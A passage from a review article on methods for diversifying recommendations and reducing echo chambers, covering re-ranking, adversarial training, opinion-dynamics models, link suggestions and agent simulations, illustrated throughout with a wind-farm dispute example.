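Community-coverage re-ranking did best on both measures, but the percentages make its effect look larger than it was. The re-ranker raised openness from 0.34 to 0.44, which means the average share of a community's links that lead outside it rose from 67% to 72%. The number of categories in the top 20 rose only from 5.1 to 5.4, so most of the gain in entropy came from spreading articles more evenly across mostly the same categories.

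Choosing a different recommender made more difference than any of the five strategies. Without any of them, DKN had an openness of 0.93 and higher entropy than the re-ranked model. If DKN is accurate enough for a platform, switching to it could diversify recommendations more than re-ranking a narrower model. The entropy scores may be unreliable, though. Another recommender, LSTUR, has a score of 2.79, but an average of 6.1 categories per list allows at most 2.60 bits, and even less in nats.

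The researchers credit the community penalty with the largest gains in category diversity and openness on Microsoft News, but in their own figures it ranks second from last on openness and near the bottom on both measures of category diversity. One possible reason is that the penalty multiplies relevance, while the re-ranker adds a fixed bonus. In Ruth's example, a penalty weight of 0.2 lowers B to 0.68 and C to 0.64. Both scores are still above the engineer's 0.62, so the order doesn't change, whereas a bonus weight of 0.2 put the engineer third.

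On Adressa, two strategies made individual readers' recommendations more diverse but made communities more closed. Content diversity regularisation raised entropy by 2% and lowered openness by 9%. Long-term attention raised entropy by 4% and lowered openness by 20%. This can happen because a list may cover crime, sport and weather and still consist of articles that the reader's own community clicks on. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, describes a related conflict between diversifying what one user consumes and diversifying consumption across users. Community-coverage re-ranking raised entropy by 3% and openness by 11% on Adressa, although the number of categories fell slightly.

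None of the strategies much changed what the simulated readers clicked. Even with re-ranking on Microsoft News, the share of clicks in familiar categories fell only from 98.5% to 98.1%. This measure has little room to change, but the result still suggests that a more varied list may not lead to more varied reading.

The researchers report that accuracy scores fluctuated by about 2%. They give a single figure for all the strategies, so it is unclear how much the most effective one reduced accuracy.

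### Removing community information during training

Tang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the news study, intervene earlier by changing how the model is trained. Their framework, CD-CGCN, can be added to many existing recommenders.

On Gowalla, 78% of the items in users' histories came from their own community, compared with 90% of their top 20 recommendations. The recommenders tended to exaggerate users' existing patterns. The increase was generally larger for users whose histories were already more inward-looking, while the most outward-looking users had a slightly smaller share of items from their own community in their recommendations than in their histories.

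These recommenders represent every user and item as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. An item scores highly for a user when the two embeddings match. Tang and colleagues found that embeddings from the same community cluster together, so items from a user's own community are likely to score highly. CD-CGCN is designed to break up these clusters while still predicting what people will choose.

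The method first makes the community pattern easier to detect. A graph network passes information between the embeddings of users and the items they have chosen, giving more weight to items from communities the user favours. If eight of Ruth's ten past items came from campaigners and two from gardeners, campaign items get a weight of 0.8 and gardening items 0.2, before some rescaling. A second, small network called the discriminator then predicts from the output which community each user and item belongs to.

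The recommender and the discriminator train against each other. The combined loss, which the recommender tries to lower, is

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \beta L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures the recommender's errors in predicting choices and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures the discriminator's errors in guessing communities. The discriminator adjusts itself to make fewer errors. The recommender adjusts its embeddings to predict choices well and to make the discriminator's guesses worse, because of the minus sign. The higher $\beta$ is, the more it sacrifices prediction to hide community membership. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the discriminator's corrections before they reach the recommender, so one training run can do both jobs.

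CD-CGCN also changes the examples the recommender learns from. In ordinary training, the model compares an item the user chose with a random item the user did not choose, and learns to rank the chosen item higher. CD-CGCN draws more of the unchosen items from the user's own community, so the model more often learns to rank those items lower.

Finally, it blends the new model's scores with those of the original one. The new model's weight for user $u$ is

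$$\eta_u = \frac{b_u}{2\bar{b}}$$

where $b_u$ is the share of the user's history that comes from their own community and $\bar{b}$ is the average share. With an average of 78%, someone whose whole history lies inside their community gets a weight of 0.64 on the new model, and someone with 39% gets 0.25. Everyone gets some treatment, but members of a closed sub-network get more, and the platform does not have to decide who counts as a member.

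Tang and colleagues tested the framework with four recommenders on three datasets. With LightGCN, the most accurate of the four before the change, the top 20 recommendations changed as follows:

| Data | Own-community share, before | Own-community share, after | Recall, before | Recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places) | 90.9% | 88.6% | 18.25% | 18.54% |
| Amazon (books) | 80.8% | 74.0% | 4.16% | 4.47% |
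| MovieLens (films) | 65.1% | 59.4% | 19.91% | 20.31% |

Accuracy and diversity both improved, so there was no simple trade-off between them. But the gains in diversity were small. In a list of 20 items, they were about half an item on Gowalla, one on MovieLens and one and a half on Amazon. Even with this gain, the Gowalla lists were more concentrated on users' own communities than the users' histories were.

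The gain in accuracy also seems to come mostly from the new way of sampling unchosen items rather than from hiding communities. When Tang and colleagues went back to ordinary sampling on the Amazon data, recall dropped to 4.19%, almost the same as the original recommender's 4.16%. When they kept the new sampling but removed the discriminator, recall was 4.41% and the own-community share went back up to 78.5%, which suggests that the discriminator mainly helped diversity.

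A simpler method, a version of MMR that balances communities, cut the own-community share on the Amazon data to 74.4%, nearly as far as CD-CGCN did, with recall of 4.14%. It might have matched CD-CGCN on accuracy too if it had started from a model trained with the same sampling as CD-CGCN.

The usual trade-off between diversity and accuracy reappears when the treatment is stronger. Without the blending step, the own-community share on the Amazon data fell to 62.4%, but recall also fell, to 4.02%, which is below the original recommender's. Raising $\beta$ also reduced both the own-community share and precision on all three datasets.

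Recommending fewer items from the user's own community also doesn't guarantee a better spread over the other communities. On MovieLens, lists from three of the four recommenders were spread slightly less evenly over communities after the change, even though fewer items came from the user's own. Some of the freed places probably went to communities that were already well represented.

Hidden data favor inward-looking lists, so Tang and colleagues built a second test set to correct for this, with at most one hidden item per community for each user. On Gowalla this cut the hidden items from 217,274 to 41,636. CD-CGCN improved accuracy more on this set than on the original, which suggests that it is better at finding the outside items a user would choose. But users found and chose every item in the corrected set without the intervention, so the test is more informative about people who already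 have some outside interests than about someone like Ruth, whose history might contain almost none.

### Targeting one dimension

Communities that an algorithm identifies from clicks may not differ in their views. In a study presented in 2022, Gao and colleagues tried to diversify recommendations along one chosen dimension, such as politics. They tested their method on recommendations of Reddit communities and Yelp restaurants.

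Their recommender is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a user's history into a short list of numbers and then expands it into a predicted score for every item. To find the political direction among those numbers, they sampled ten users who had visited only Republican communities (out of the two political camps) and ten who had visited only Democratic ones, and trained a simple classifier to separate them. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results into a direction $v$. They then changed each user's numbers $z$ before producing recommendations:

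$$\hat{z} = z - (1-\lambda)\frac{z \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The fraction measures how far the user leans along $v$. Suppose a user has only two numbers, 3 for political leaning and 4 for interest in economics. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the political number falls to 0.6 and the economic one stays at 4. The recommender would then suggest economics communities with a weaker political slant. MMR cannot guarantee this, because it treats any difference between items as variety.

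"Targeted" here refers to the dimension, and the method does not single out members of closed groups. But it changes strong partisans more, because it removes a fixed share of each person's leaning. With the same setting, someone whose political number is 1 moves by 0.8, while the user above moves by 2.4.

The new method moved recommendations for Republican-leaning Reddit users towards the political centre, while ordinary MMR did not. At the same level of relevance, the new method also balanced the two sides better. A version of MMR aimed only at the political dimension produced lists with almost no relevance (NDCG of about 0.004). That comparison is less informative than it looks, because this version replaced ordinary relevance with political closeness, so nothing kept its suggestions on subjects the user cared about.

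The method recommends fewer items from either extreme, so it makes lists more moderate as well as more balanced. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a variant that removes the user's leaning, shifts the result at random along the political direction ten times and averages the predicted scores. Users got items from a wider range of the political spectrum, but relevance fell faster. Whether Ruth should see mainly moderate posts about wind power or strong arguments from both sides cannot be decided from accuracy scores, so a platform would have to make that choice itself.

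The method also needs reliable examples of each side. On Reddit, a community's name often indicates its political leaning. For wind power, a platform would first have to identify supporters and opponents.

### What past clicks cannot show

People may also click on something for reasons that are missing from the data. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an offline election debate that leads thousands of people, including some with no connection to one another, to read and share political posts at the same time. A recommender trained on those clicks may treat them as evidence of shared, lasting preferences and keep sending these people similar material. A test on recorded data could then score the mistaken recommendations as correct, because clicks from the same burst of activity can be in both the training data and the hidden data.

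Yu and colleagues try to correct for this by predicting what each user will share from the user's characteristics and position in the network. They treat the gap between prediction and behaviour as a sign of outside influences and feed it back into the model. The gap also includes ordinary prediction errors, so the correction depends on how accurate the first prediction is.

It is harder to tell whether people would accept the new items. When a re-ranker moves the engineer's post into Ruth's top three, the recorded data don't include her reaction to seeing it there. She might read it, scroll past it, complain or use the platform less. Lower accuracy would not necessarily make her less satisfied, since Gao and colleagues cite user research in which diversity improved people's overall satisfaction with recommendation lists. Simulated clicks can't settle the question because they depend on the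 researchers' assumptions about how readers behave. Researchers would need live tests of diversified feeds to find out, and clicks alone would not show whether the post changed Ruth's opinion of wind power.

Offline tests are even less informative about other users. On the Amazon data, CD-CGCN moved an average of 1.4 places in each list from the user's own community to other communities, or about 72,000 places across 52,643 users. The main results are averages over all users, so they do not show which communities gained those places or whether most went to a few popular books.

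The researchers also applied each intervention to everyone, so no outsiders kept the original recommender. Even a test that changed recommendations only for a closed community would miss most of the effect on other communities, because the recorded clicks don't include replies or reactions to the new lists.

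## Mathematical models: adding links between groups

Mathematical models use a rule for how people influence one another in place of the reactions that recorded clicks don't show. Researchers can then calculate how a new link would affect everyone in the network, although the result is only as accurate as the rule.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person has a fixed inner opinion and an expressed opinion that responds to other people. Both run from −1 to 1. At each step, a person's expressed opinion becomes the average of their own inner opinion and their neighbours' latest expressed opinions:

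$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s inner opinion, $z_j$ is neighbour $j$'s expressed opinion, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between them, meaning how much they interact. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) describes the inner opinion as the one a person would hold with no outside influence. Because inner opinions never change, people can keep disagreeing indefinitely even when they are all connected.

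Suppose A is the grid engineer, with an inner opinion of +1 on wind power. B is Ruth and C is a fellow campaigner, both at −1, and the two of them share a link of weight 1. The platform then adds a link of weight 1 between A and B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new link | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After one step | 0 | −0.33 | −1 |
| After two steps | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Final opinions | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

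C doesn't move in the first step because its only neighbour, B, hasn't moved yet. In the second step, B is milder, so C becomes milder too. In this simple case of spillover, C ends up 0.25 away from its starting point even though the platform gave it no new link.

A, the outsider, moves furthest. Two-way links leave the average opinion unchanged in this model, so A moves 0.75 towards B and C, the same as their combined movement towards A. Total movement is also equal on both sides in larger groups, so if 100 members of a closed group moved by an average of 0.9 towards 900 outsiders, the outsiders would move by an average of 0.1 towards the group.

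If the link is one-way, so that B follows A but A doesn't follow back, A stays at +1, B ends at −0.2 and C at −0.6. B and C move further than they did with the two-way link because A no longer moves toward B. In the model, then, suggesting a friendship to Ruth changes the engineer's opinion, but suggesting a follow doesn't.

### Choosing which links to add

A platform can suggest only a few new contacts to each user, so it has to choose them well. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016) looks for the $k$ new links that most reduce random walk controversy (RWC) in a network with two sides. RWC is a score based on how rarely random walks cross between the sides. In the paper's networks, a link means that one user retweeted another, so each new link requires someone to endorse the other side's content, not just see it.

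There are too many combinations of links to check them all. The network for one hashtag, #beefban, had 1,610 users and about 2.6 million possible one-way links. A greedy method tries each link, adds the best one and starts again, which would take about 52 million calculations to choose 20 links. To avoid this, Garimella and colleagues consider only links between the best-connected users on the two sides, calculate how much each would lower RWC by itself, and take the top $k$.

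They justify the shortcut with an idealised network in which each side has one leader, whom everyone else on that side retweets. If the sides are very large and the random walker restarts 15% of the time, their formulas show that RWC stays at 0.92, its value with no new link, when an ordinary follower retweets someone from the other side, but falls to 0.51 when one leader retweets the other. This improvement comes entirely from walks that start on the retweeting leader's side, and the other side is as closed as before.

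On ten Twitter discussions, the greedy method lowered RWC most and the shortcut came fairly close. But the greedy method's suggestions were not very realistic: in the Obamacare debate, one of its top links ran from Mitt Romney to Barack Obama. The researchers tried a second version that multiplies each link's effect by the chance that the user would accept it, estimated from how often users with similar positions had retweeted one another. A link that would lower RWC by 0.10 but has a 1% chance of acceptance has an expected reduction of 0.001, compared with 0.003 for a link that would lower it by 0.03 and has a 10% chance. This version paired less famous users who had more in common, such as a gun-control organisation and a conservative radio host, and lowered RWC nearly as much. Nobody sent the suggestions to real users, so it's unclear how many they would have accepted.

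Standard algorithms for recommending contacts often suggest friends of friends, who tend to belong to the same group. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which friend-of-friend links increased polarization and random links reduced it. A platform could therefore make a closed community more closed by suggesting more friends of friends.

### Shortening the way out

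RWC gives one score for a whole network, so the score can be low even if some people remain stuck on one side. *RePBubLik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) gives each page its own bubble radius, which is the expected number of clicks before a reader who follows links at random reaches a page with the opposite view, up to a maximum session length. The model covers web pages whose views never change, so the radius measures what readers could come across, not what they think.

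Suppose a page has a bubble radius of 10 and nine outgoing links, and an editor adds a tenth link to a page on the other side. If readers choose among the ten links at random, a tenth of them now reach the other side in one click instead of an average of ten. The radius falls by at least $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ clicks, and by more if readers often return to the page and get another chance to take the new link.

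Other pages on the same side also benefit, depending on how often and how soon their readers reach the edited page. The algorithm therefore prioritises pages that many trapped readers soon reach and where they are likely to use a new link. It adds links one at a time and recalculates after each. Under mild conditions, the total improvement is provably within a constant factor of the best possible.

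This spillover doesn't extend to readers who start on the other side. They have already left their own side by the time they reach the edited page, so the new link can't shorten their trip out. If they are also closed off, they need links of their own.

Haddadan and colleagues tested a faster version, which calculates the pages' positions only once, on eight networks from Wikipedia, Amazon and political blogs. Among Wikipedia's pages on abortion, 86% on one side and 89% on the other had a radius of at least five clicks. The new links often reduced the number of such pages to zero. The gains from the method for lowering RWC levelled off early, because it kept attaching links to the same few prominent pages, and a standard link recommender barely helped or made matters worse. On the political blogs, however, adding links to randomly chosen central pages worked better than the new algorithm.

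The measure also treats every page with the opposite view as an equally good destination for a new link, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. For Ruth, a link to the engineer's explanation of backup power and a link to a post mocking villagers would score the same. *Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges* (2023) extends the approach to the longest expected trip between two groups as well as the average one. Using the longest trip gives priority to the most isolated pages, but the paper doesn't address the quality of the destination.

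### When a platform reduces disagreement

The Friedkin-Johnsen model also suggests how a platform could divide its users without intending to. Chitra and Musco use three measures. Polarization, $P$, is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. Disagreement, $D$, is the sum of squared differences between linked people, multiplied by the weights of their links. Internal conflict, $I$, is the sum of squared gaps between people's expressed and inner opinions. Once opinions have settled,

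$$P + 2D + I = \text{constant}$$

for any given set of inner opinions, whatever the links.

In the three-person example, polarization is 2.67 before the A–B link, and disagreement and internal conflict are both zero. After the link, polarization is 0.54, disagreement is 0.625 and internal conflict is 0.875, and the weighted total is still 2.67. The link lowers polarization but connects two people who disagree. A platform that expects people to spend more time on content they agree with would have an incentive to weaken that link.

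In Chitra and Musco's model, users' opinions settle, the platform shifts weight between links to reduce disagreement, and the cycle repeats. The platform must keep each user's total interaction constant, and a parameter $\epsilon$ limits how far the weights as a whole may depart from their original values. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, polarization rose about 700-fold in a network of 556 Reddit users and about 60-fold in one of 548 Twitter users. Disagreement also rose in the Reddit network, even though the platform changed the weights to reduce it.

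These multiples are so large partly because polarization started close to zero. It can't exceed the number of users, which is 556 in the Reddit network, so that network must have started below 0.8. A 700-fold increase in squared distance from the average is also only a 26-fold increase in typical distance. The inner opinions are rough estimates, because the researchers inferred expressed opinions from the wording of users' posts and then ran the model backwards to get the inner ones. The experiment shows that the model is very sensitive to reweighting, but the researchers did not observe anyone changing their mind.

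Their analysis of an idealised network explains the sensitivity. Two equal groups hold inner opinions of +1 and −1, and each person has an average of $c$ links to the other group. Polarization per person is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1+2c)^2}$$

The formula gives 1 with no cross-group links, 0.11 with one per person and 0.04 with two. The number of links inside each group doesn't matter, because people there already share an opinion. Chitra and Musco call this a "fragile consensus", because a few cross-group links keep opinions close and removing some of them lets opinions diverge. The formula is encouraging for a de-homogenising intervention, since the first few links have most of the effect.

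A small change to the platform's goal largely prevented the damage. The researchers added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared link weights. If a user divides 10 units of interaction equally between two contacts, the squares add up to 50, whereas a split of 9 and 1 gives 82. The penalty discourages the platform from concentrating people's attention on a few contacts. With it, polarization rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%, however much freedom the platform had to change weights. The penalty requires no information about anyone's politics, which makes it easier to use than most of the methods above. However, it protects existing links between groups and would do little for a group that has none.

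### Steering a majority

A platform could use the same tools to decide a vote. Suppose B and C both start at −1 and follow A, and A follows neither of them. Both end at 0, which is neutral, even though they outnumber A. If the platform doubles the weight of those two links, both end at +0.33, so the majority has changed sides.

Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, studied this on a larger scale. They added one-way links to push the median opinion past the midpoint, which puts at least half the users on the target side. Two of their methods look for people close to the midpoint and have them follow accounts that lean further towards that side. The best methods changed the majority in all three networks with real opinion data:

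| Network | Added links, as a share of existing links | Added links per user or blog |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | about 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | about 27% | 3.6 |

The Reddit network was the easiest partly because its median was already near the midpoint. The study also assumes that users accept every suggested link.

Success depended on who held the favourable opinions and where they were in the network. In one set of tests, Biondi and colleagues simulated 100 people in two communities, 20 of whom favoured the target side. When all 20 belonged to one community, the median started further from the target than when they were scattered, because their influence rarely reached the other community. New links then generally shifted the median more, since they exposed the other community to a whole cluster of supporters. When supporters were clustered and opinions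 varied moderately, the best method reached the target at the largest budget tested, but no method did when supporters were scattered. *PACIFIER* (2026) describes a related pattern in which averaging smooths out opposing opinions that are mixed at random, but leaves people polarized when opinions line up with weakly connected camps. A closed group may therefore have little influence on outsiders until a platform links it to them, and considerable influence afterwards.

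The results also depended on how easily the best-connected users changed their minds. On the Twitter network, supporters of the target side tended to be well connected. When the researchers made the best-connected users the most open to influence, no method reached the target, because the supporters drifted away from it. When they made those users the most stubborn, several methods succeeded with fewer links.

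The studies use different versions of the model, which predict very different effects from a single link. Suppose everyone on both sides of the wind-farm dispute has 149 links to their own side and one to the other. In the version Chitra and Musco use, a person's inner opinion counts as much as one neighbour's opinion, so Ruth's gets 1/151 of the weight. Opinions end at ±0.33. In Biondi and colleagues' main version, the inner opinion always gets 20% of the weight, and everyone the person follows shares the other 80%. Opinions then end at ±0.95, almost where they started. The second version seems more realistic for someone with strong views and many contacts. If it is, consensus is less fragile than the first version implies, and a few links would do little to open a closed group.

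### If contact repels

In the two-way version of the model, a new link can never raise the sum of polarization and disagreement, which *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) uses as a target for choosing links. This result depends on the assumption that contact always draws opinions together, so it doesn't guarantee that bridging is safe.

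Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, assume instead that people move towards those whose views they tolerate and away from everyone else. By default, a person moves by a quarter of the gap between the two views, whether towards or away. Suppose A is at +0.6, B and C are at −0.6, and B does not tolerate A's view. Contact with A pushes B to −0.9. C still tolerates B, so when they meet, C moves to −0.675. C again had no new link, but this time the spillover makes C more extreme.

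In one set of simulations, opinions run from 0 to 1 and people meet those with different views less often. When people tolerated a difference in opinion of 0.3, frequent contact with distant views quickly drove the population to the extremes, while rare contact left a stable moderate majority. When they tolerated a difference of 0.5 or more, opinions converged at all but the lowest levels of contact. More contact with distant views could therefore help a tolerant group but harm an intolerant one.

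*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) compared feeds in two versions of a model. When opinions could only move closer together, a feed that ignored opinions brought groups together, and one that favoured similar opinions kept them apart. When large differences could also push opinions further apart, the ranking reversed. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, polarization reached 0.98 with the feed that ignored opinions, 0.89 with one that promoted controversy and 0.66 with the one that favoured similar opinions.

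An opinion-blind feed drives the groups to the extremes faster because it shows people more posts from the opposing group. Once two groups have settled at −0.6 and +0.6, half of an opinion-blind feed comes from the opposing group, compared with under 1% of a similarity-based feed. In a simplified version of the model, the groups reach the extremes about 400 times faster with the opinion-blind feed. The similarity-based feed only delays this, because the few opposing posts it shows still push people apart.

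Both studies describe the evidence for repulsion as mixed, and even if it occurs, it may not keep driving people further apart. Axelrod and colleagues found that polarization roughly halved when people spent 1% of their turns moving back towards their original position. At 4% or more, it stayed close to its low starting level. The fixed inner opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model similarly holds people near their original views, so a model that combined it with repulsion might predict modest harm instead of a split into two extremes.

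RWC and bubble radius don't detect this harm. They are calculated from links, so they improve by the same amount whether a new contact wins Ruth over or infuriates her. If people are repelled by views far from their own, the platform should connect her with someone whose views differ moderately from hers, such as a campaigner who accepts offshore turbines. Linking the two sides' leaders would be riskier, because their views may be far apart and their reactions reach the most followers. But *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, also describes versions in which hostility depends on the relationship between two people, whatever their opinions. If Ruth distrusts anyone who works for the grid, a more moderate engineer would repel her too.

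## Simulated users: what diversification does inside a closed group

Most of the mathematical models add links to a network and keep the existing links fixed. On a real platform, users also unfollow people, and the recommender keeps making suggestions while contacts and opinions change. Simulations can include all of this. Researchers create artificial users, called agents, give each one an opinion and some contacts, and simulate the same network with and without an intervention. Agents in older simulations follow rules the researchers wrote, while in newer ones a language model generates each agent's actions.

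### A people recommender in a loop

Cinus and colleagues built a simulation framework called PROD to study people recommenders. Each network has 400 users, about 5,500 follow links and an opinion between 0 and 1 for every user. In each round, every user has two interactions. These are usually with accounts the user already follows, but occasionally the recommender suggests a new account, which the user accepts with some probability. A user who accepts follows the new account, drops an old contact at random and interacts with the new account. Dropping a contact represents limited attention and keeps the number of links constant. The recommender stops once the number of suggestions reaches 40% of the number of links, about halfway through the run, and opinions then continue to change without it.

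Cinus and colleagues ran every simulation with two rules for how opinions change. Under the bounded confidence rule, people respond only to views within 0.2 of their own, and they move a fifth of the way toward them. Ruth, at 0.10, moves to 0.13 after interacting with a campaigner at 0.25, but doesn't move after interacting with the grid engineer at 0.90.

The second rule, called the epistemological model, is for questions with a correct answer. In this model, clinicians choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.5% of the time. Only clinicians who believe the new drug is better try it, on 15 patients a round, and their contacts learn from the results. If an undecided clinician, with a belief of 0.5, hears of nine successes in 15, that belief rises to 0.515. If everyone in a closed group doubts the new drug, nobody tries it, so the group never produces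 the evidence that would correct its mistake.

The starting networks differ in how many links stay inside communities and in how likely members are to share their community's opinion. For each combination, Cinus and colleagues ran 500 simulations with each of four recommenders and compared them with runs without one. One recommender suggests people who share contacts with the user. Two use random walks, which can reach more distant users, and one of these is based on the method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow". The fourth is idealised and matches people with similar opinions.

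All four recommenders strengthened echo chambers when most members shared their community's opinion but communities still had many links between them. Ruth's group might have looked like this in its first weeks, when the campaigners still followed many other people. The recommenders made little difference in networks that were already homophilous and segregated. Some random-walk recommendations weakened echo chambers in divided networks by suggesting people from other communities.

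The effects were statistically significant but small. In the most homophilous and least segregated networks tested, with a random-walk recommender called personalised PageRank, the neighbour correlation index (NCI) rose by 0.08 under the bounded confidence rule and by 0.02 under the epistemological rule. Random walk controversy (RWC) rose by 0.13 in the same networks and by 0.03 or less in segregated ones. A platform that only removed this bias from its recommender would therefore gain little in a group that had already closed.

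### Replacing some of the suggestions

Cinus and colleagues also tested three policies that go further. Each replaces a share of the PageRank suggestions with other accounts:

- accounts picked at random
- accounts with different opinions, with a probability proportional to the difference
- popular accounts.

The opinion-based policy reduced echo chambers most, and its advantage was clearest on NCI. Random suggestions did slightly better than suggestions of popular accounts. Replacing even a small share of suggestions reversed the recommender's effect on both NCI and RWC, though this effect was small to begin with and therefore easier to reverse.

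Cinus and colleagues call the policies idealised and acknowledge that real users may be unlikely to follow someone with very different views. A lower NCI also doesn't mean that anyone has changed their mind. Under the bounded confidence rule, following the engineer would change what Ruth can see but not her opinion, because their opinions are more than 0.2 apart. It would still lower NCI, because the engineer's opinion would count towards the average of the people she follows.

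The results also depend heavily on which contacts users drop. When Cinus and colleagues made users more likely to drop people with different opinions, echo chambers grew much stronger in most networks. These are the changes in NCI under the bounded confidence rule, compared with a run without a recommender:

| Starting network | Users drop contacts at random | Users tend to drop dissimilar contacts |
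|---|---|---|
| Low homophily, weakly separated communities | −0.03 | 0.64 |
| Low homophily, strongly separated communities | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| High homophily, weakly separated communities | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| High homophily, strongly separated communities | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The rise from 0.08 to 0.76 combines the effect of the recommender with that of users' own choices about whom to drop, because nobody follows or drops anyone in the comparison runs. Other changes to the simulation mattered far less. Making users more likely to drop unpopular contacts, or giving them different levels of openness to suggestions, moved NCI by no more than 0.02.

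When recommendations are meant to make a group more diverse, users may follow someone new and then unfollow them a few days later. The tests of the three policies don't include this unfollowing, so they probably overestimate how long the new links would last.

### When people choose their contacts faster than contacts change them

Steglich (2018), in *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail*, argues that people's choice of contacts can overwhelm the influence those contacts have on them. The simulations start from a survey of 245 pupils at one school, who named up to six friends and reported how much they smoked. Over a year, each pupil had an estimated 13.9 opportunities to change a friendship, more than twice as many as they had to change their smoking.

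Steglich then reran the year, varying how fast friendships changed from zero to three times the observed speed, and pupils' preference for friends with similar smoking habits from zero to twice its observed strength. With the observed preference, speed made no difference to how alike friends were. Faster change made friends more alike when the preference was stronger than observed, and less alike when it was weaker.

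On this account, a small shift in preferences could have a large effect in either direction on online platforms, where people can change contacts quickly and easily. This is encouraging for platforms that want to diversify suggestions, but a recommender may have a smaller effect than a real change in preference. In the simulations where the network opened up, the pupils themselves cared less about similarity, whereas a recommender can suggest the engineer to Ruth without making her any less keen on campaigners.

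The second set of simulations tested whether a few well-connected people could change everyone else. Steglich fixed the smoking level of the most popular 15% of pupils and measured how closely the others followed it. The popular pupils had the most influence when friendships never changed, and less when friendships changed faster or pupils were choosier. A platform that persuaded the best-known campaigners to share outside views could face the same problem, because members might replace those campaigners with others before the new views spread. Steglich notes that popularity tends to reinforce itself online, which would help well-known accounts keep their influence.

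*The Dual Echo Chamber* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2021) adds active distrust of outsiders, which PROD and the school simulations leave out. It distinguishes two types of closed group. In an epistemic echo chamber, members lack outside information because of how the network is built. In an ideological echo chamber, they discredit outside sources to protect a shared worldview. The paper's simulations indicated that the two types need fundamentally different diversification strategies. If Ruth has never come across the engineer's explanation of backup power, showing it to her fills a gap. If the group has convinced her that grid engineers are paid to lie, showing her more of their posts may achieve nothing, and the same facts might do better coming from a fellow campaigner.

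### Mixing similar opinions with shared contacts

People recommenders commonly rely on both similar interests and shared contacts. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, varied the balance between the two. The chance that their recommender suggests user $j$ to user $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \rho H_{ij} + (1-\rho) S_{ij}$$

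where $H_{ij}$ is based on how similar their opinions are, $S_{ij}$ is based on how many contacts they share, and $\rho$ is the weight on opinions. Users accept every suggestion and drop a random contact in exchange. Each user's opinion then shifts under the influence of their contacts' opinions. With random suggestions everyone in this model ends up agreeing, so any lasting division comes from the recommender.

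Two exponents determine how strongly the recommender favours similar opinions and shared contacts. If the exponent for opinions is 4, halving the difference between two people's opinions makes the recommender about 16 times as likely to suggest one to the other. If the exponent for contacts is 1, someone with ten shared contacts is about ten times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. If that exponent is 0.3, they are about twice as likely.

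When both exponents were high, recommendations based mainly on similar opinions split the network into two camps of similar size with no links between them, while those based mainly on shared contacts split it into one large majority and many small, isolated groups. The second result could be worse for someone in one of the small groups, even though the network as a whole scored lower on polarization.

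Combining strong matching on opinions (a weight between about 0.5 and 0.75) with a weak preference for shared contacts worked best. The network stayed connected and opinions were less extreme. Both camps remained, but they kept links to each other. When the weight on opinions rose above 0.75, opinions became more extreme again and the camps separated.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that suggesting friends of friends increases polarization, because the shared-contact suggestions here replace suggestions of people with nearly identical opinions and work best when they depend only weakly on shared contacts, with an exponent below 0.4. An exponent of zero would ignore shared contacts and pick people at random, so some of the benefit may come from near-random suggestions. The result doesn't support adding ordinary friend-of-friend suggestions to a closed group, where nearly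 everyone who shares contacts with Ruth is another campaigner.

### Whether timing matters

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, asked whether groups separate before or after they come to disagree. They simulated 500 users who each start out following 15 others. Users see recommended posts as well as posts from people they follow, but respond only to views within a fixed distance of their own. They can unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they like.

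Opinions split before the network did when users changed their minds quickly, and after it when they changed them slowly. Where opinions and contacts changed at similar rates, recommending posts with opinions similar to the user's made the network more likely to split first. Recommending posts by people who shared contacts with the user more often led opinions to split first.

In runs where the network split first, users almost always reached agreement in the end if nobody reposted. Surprisingly, with reposting, many of these runs ended in lasting division. Users also unfollowed people about a third more often, partly because someone they agreed with could repost something they disagreed with. Ruth, for example, might unfollow a fellow campaigner who shared one of the engineer's posts. Reposting may bring outside content into a closed group, but here it also gave members more reasons to unfollow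 each other.

Zhao and colleagues suggest different interventions for different stages:

- Early on, recommend varied posts that are still within users' tolerance, and show fewer reposts.
- While groups are forming, recommend people with shared contacts if opinions are splitting first. If the network is splitting first, recommend posts and encourage reposting, which may produce several camps where there would otherwise be two.
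- Once groups have settled, use shared contacts to introduce new links.

This schedule is a hypothesis, because the runs behind it each used one recommender throughout and did not show what happens when a platform switches recommenders. The last step is the least convincing, for the same reason as with Ruth's friends of friends. Zhao and colleagues are pessimistic about breaking up groups that have already hardened, which fits PROD's finding that recommenders make little difference to segregated networks. In both models, the best time to intervene is before the group closes.

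### Language models as users

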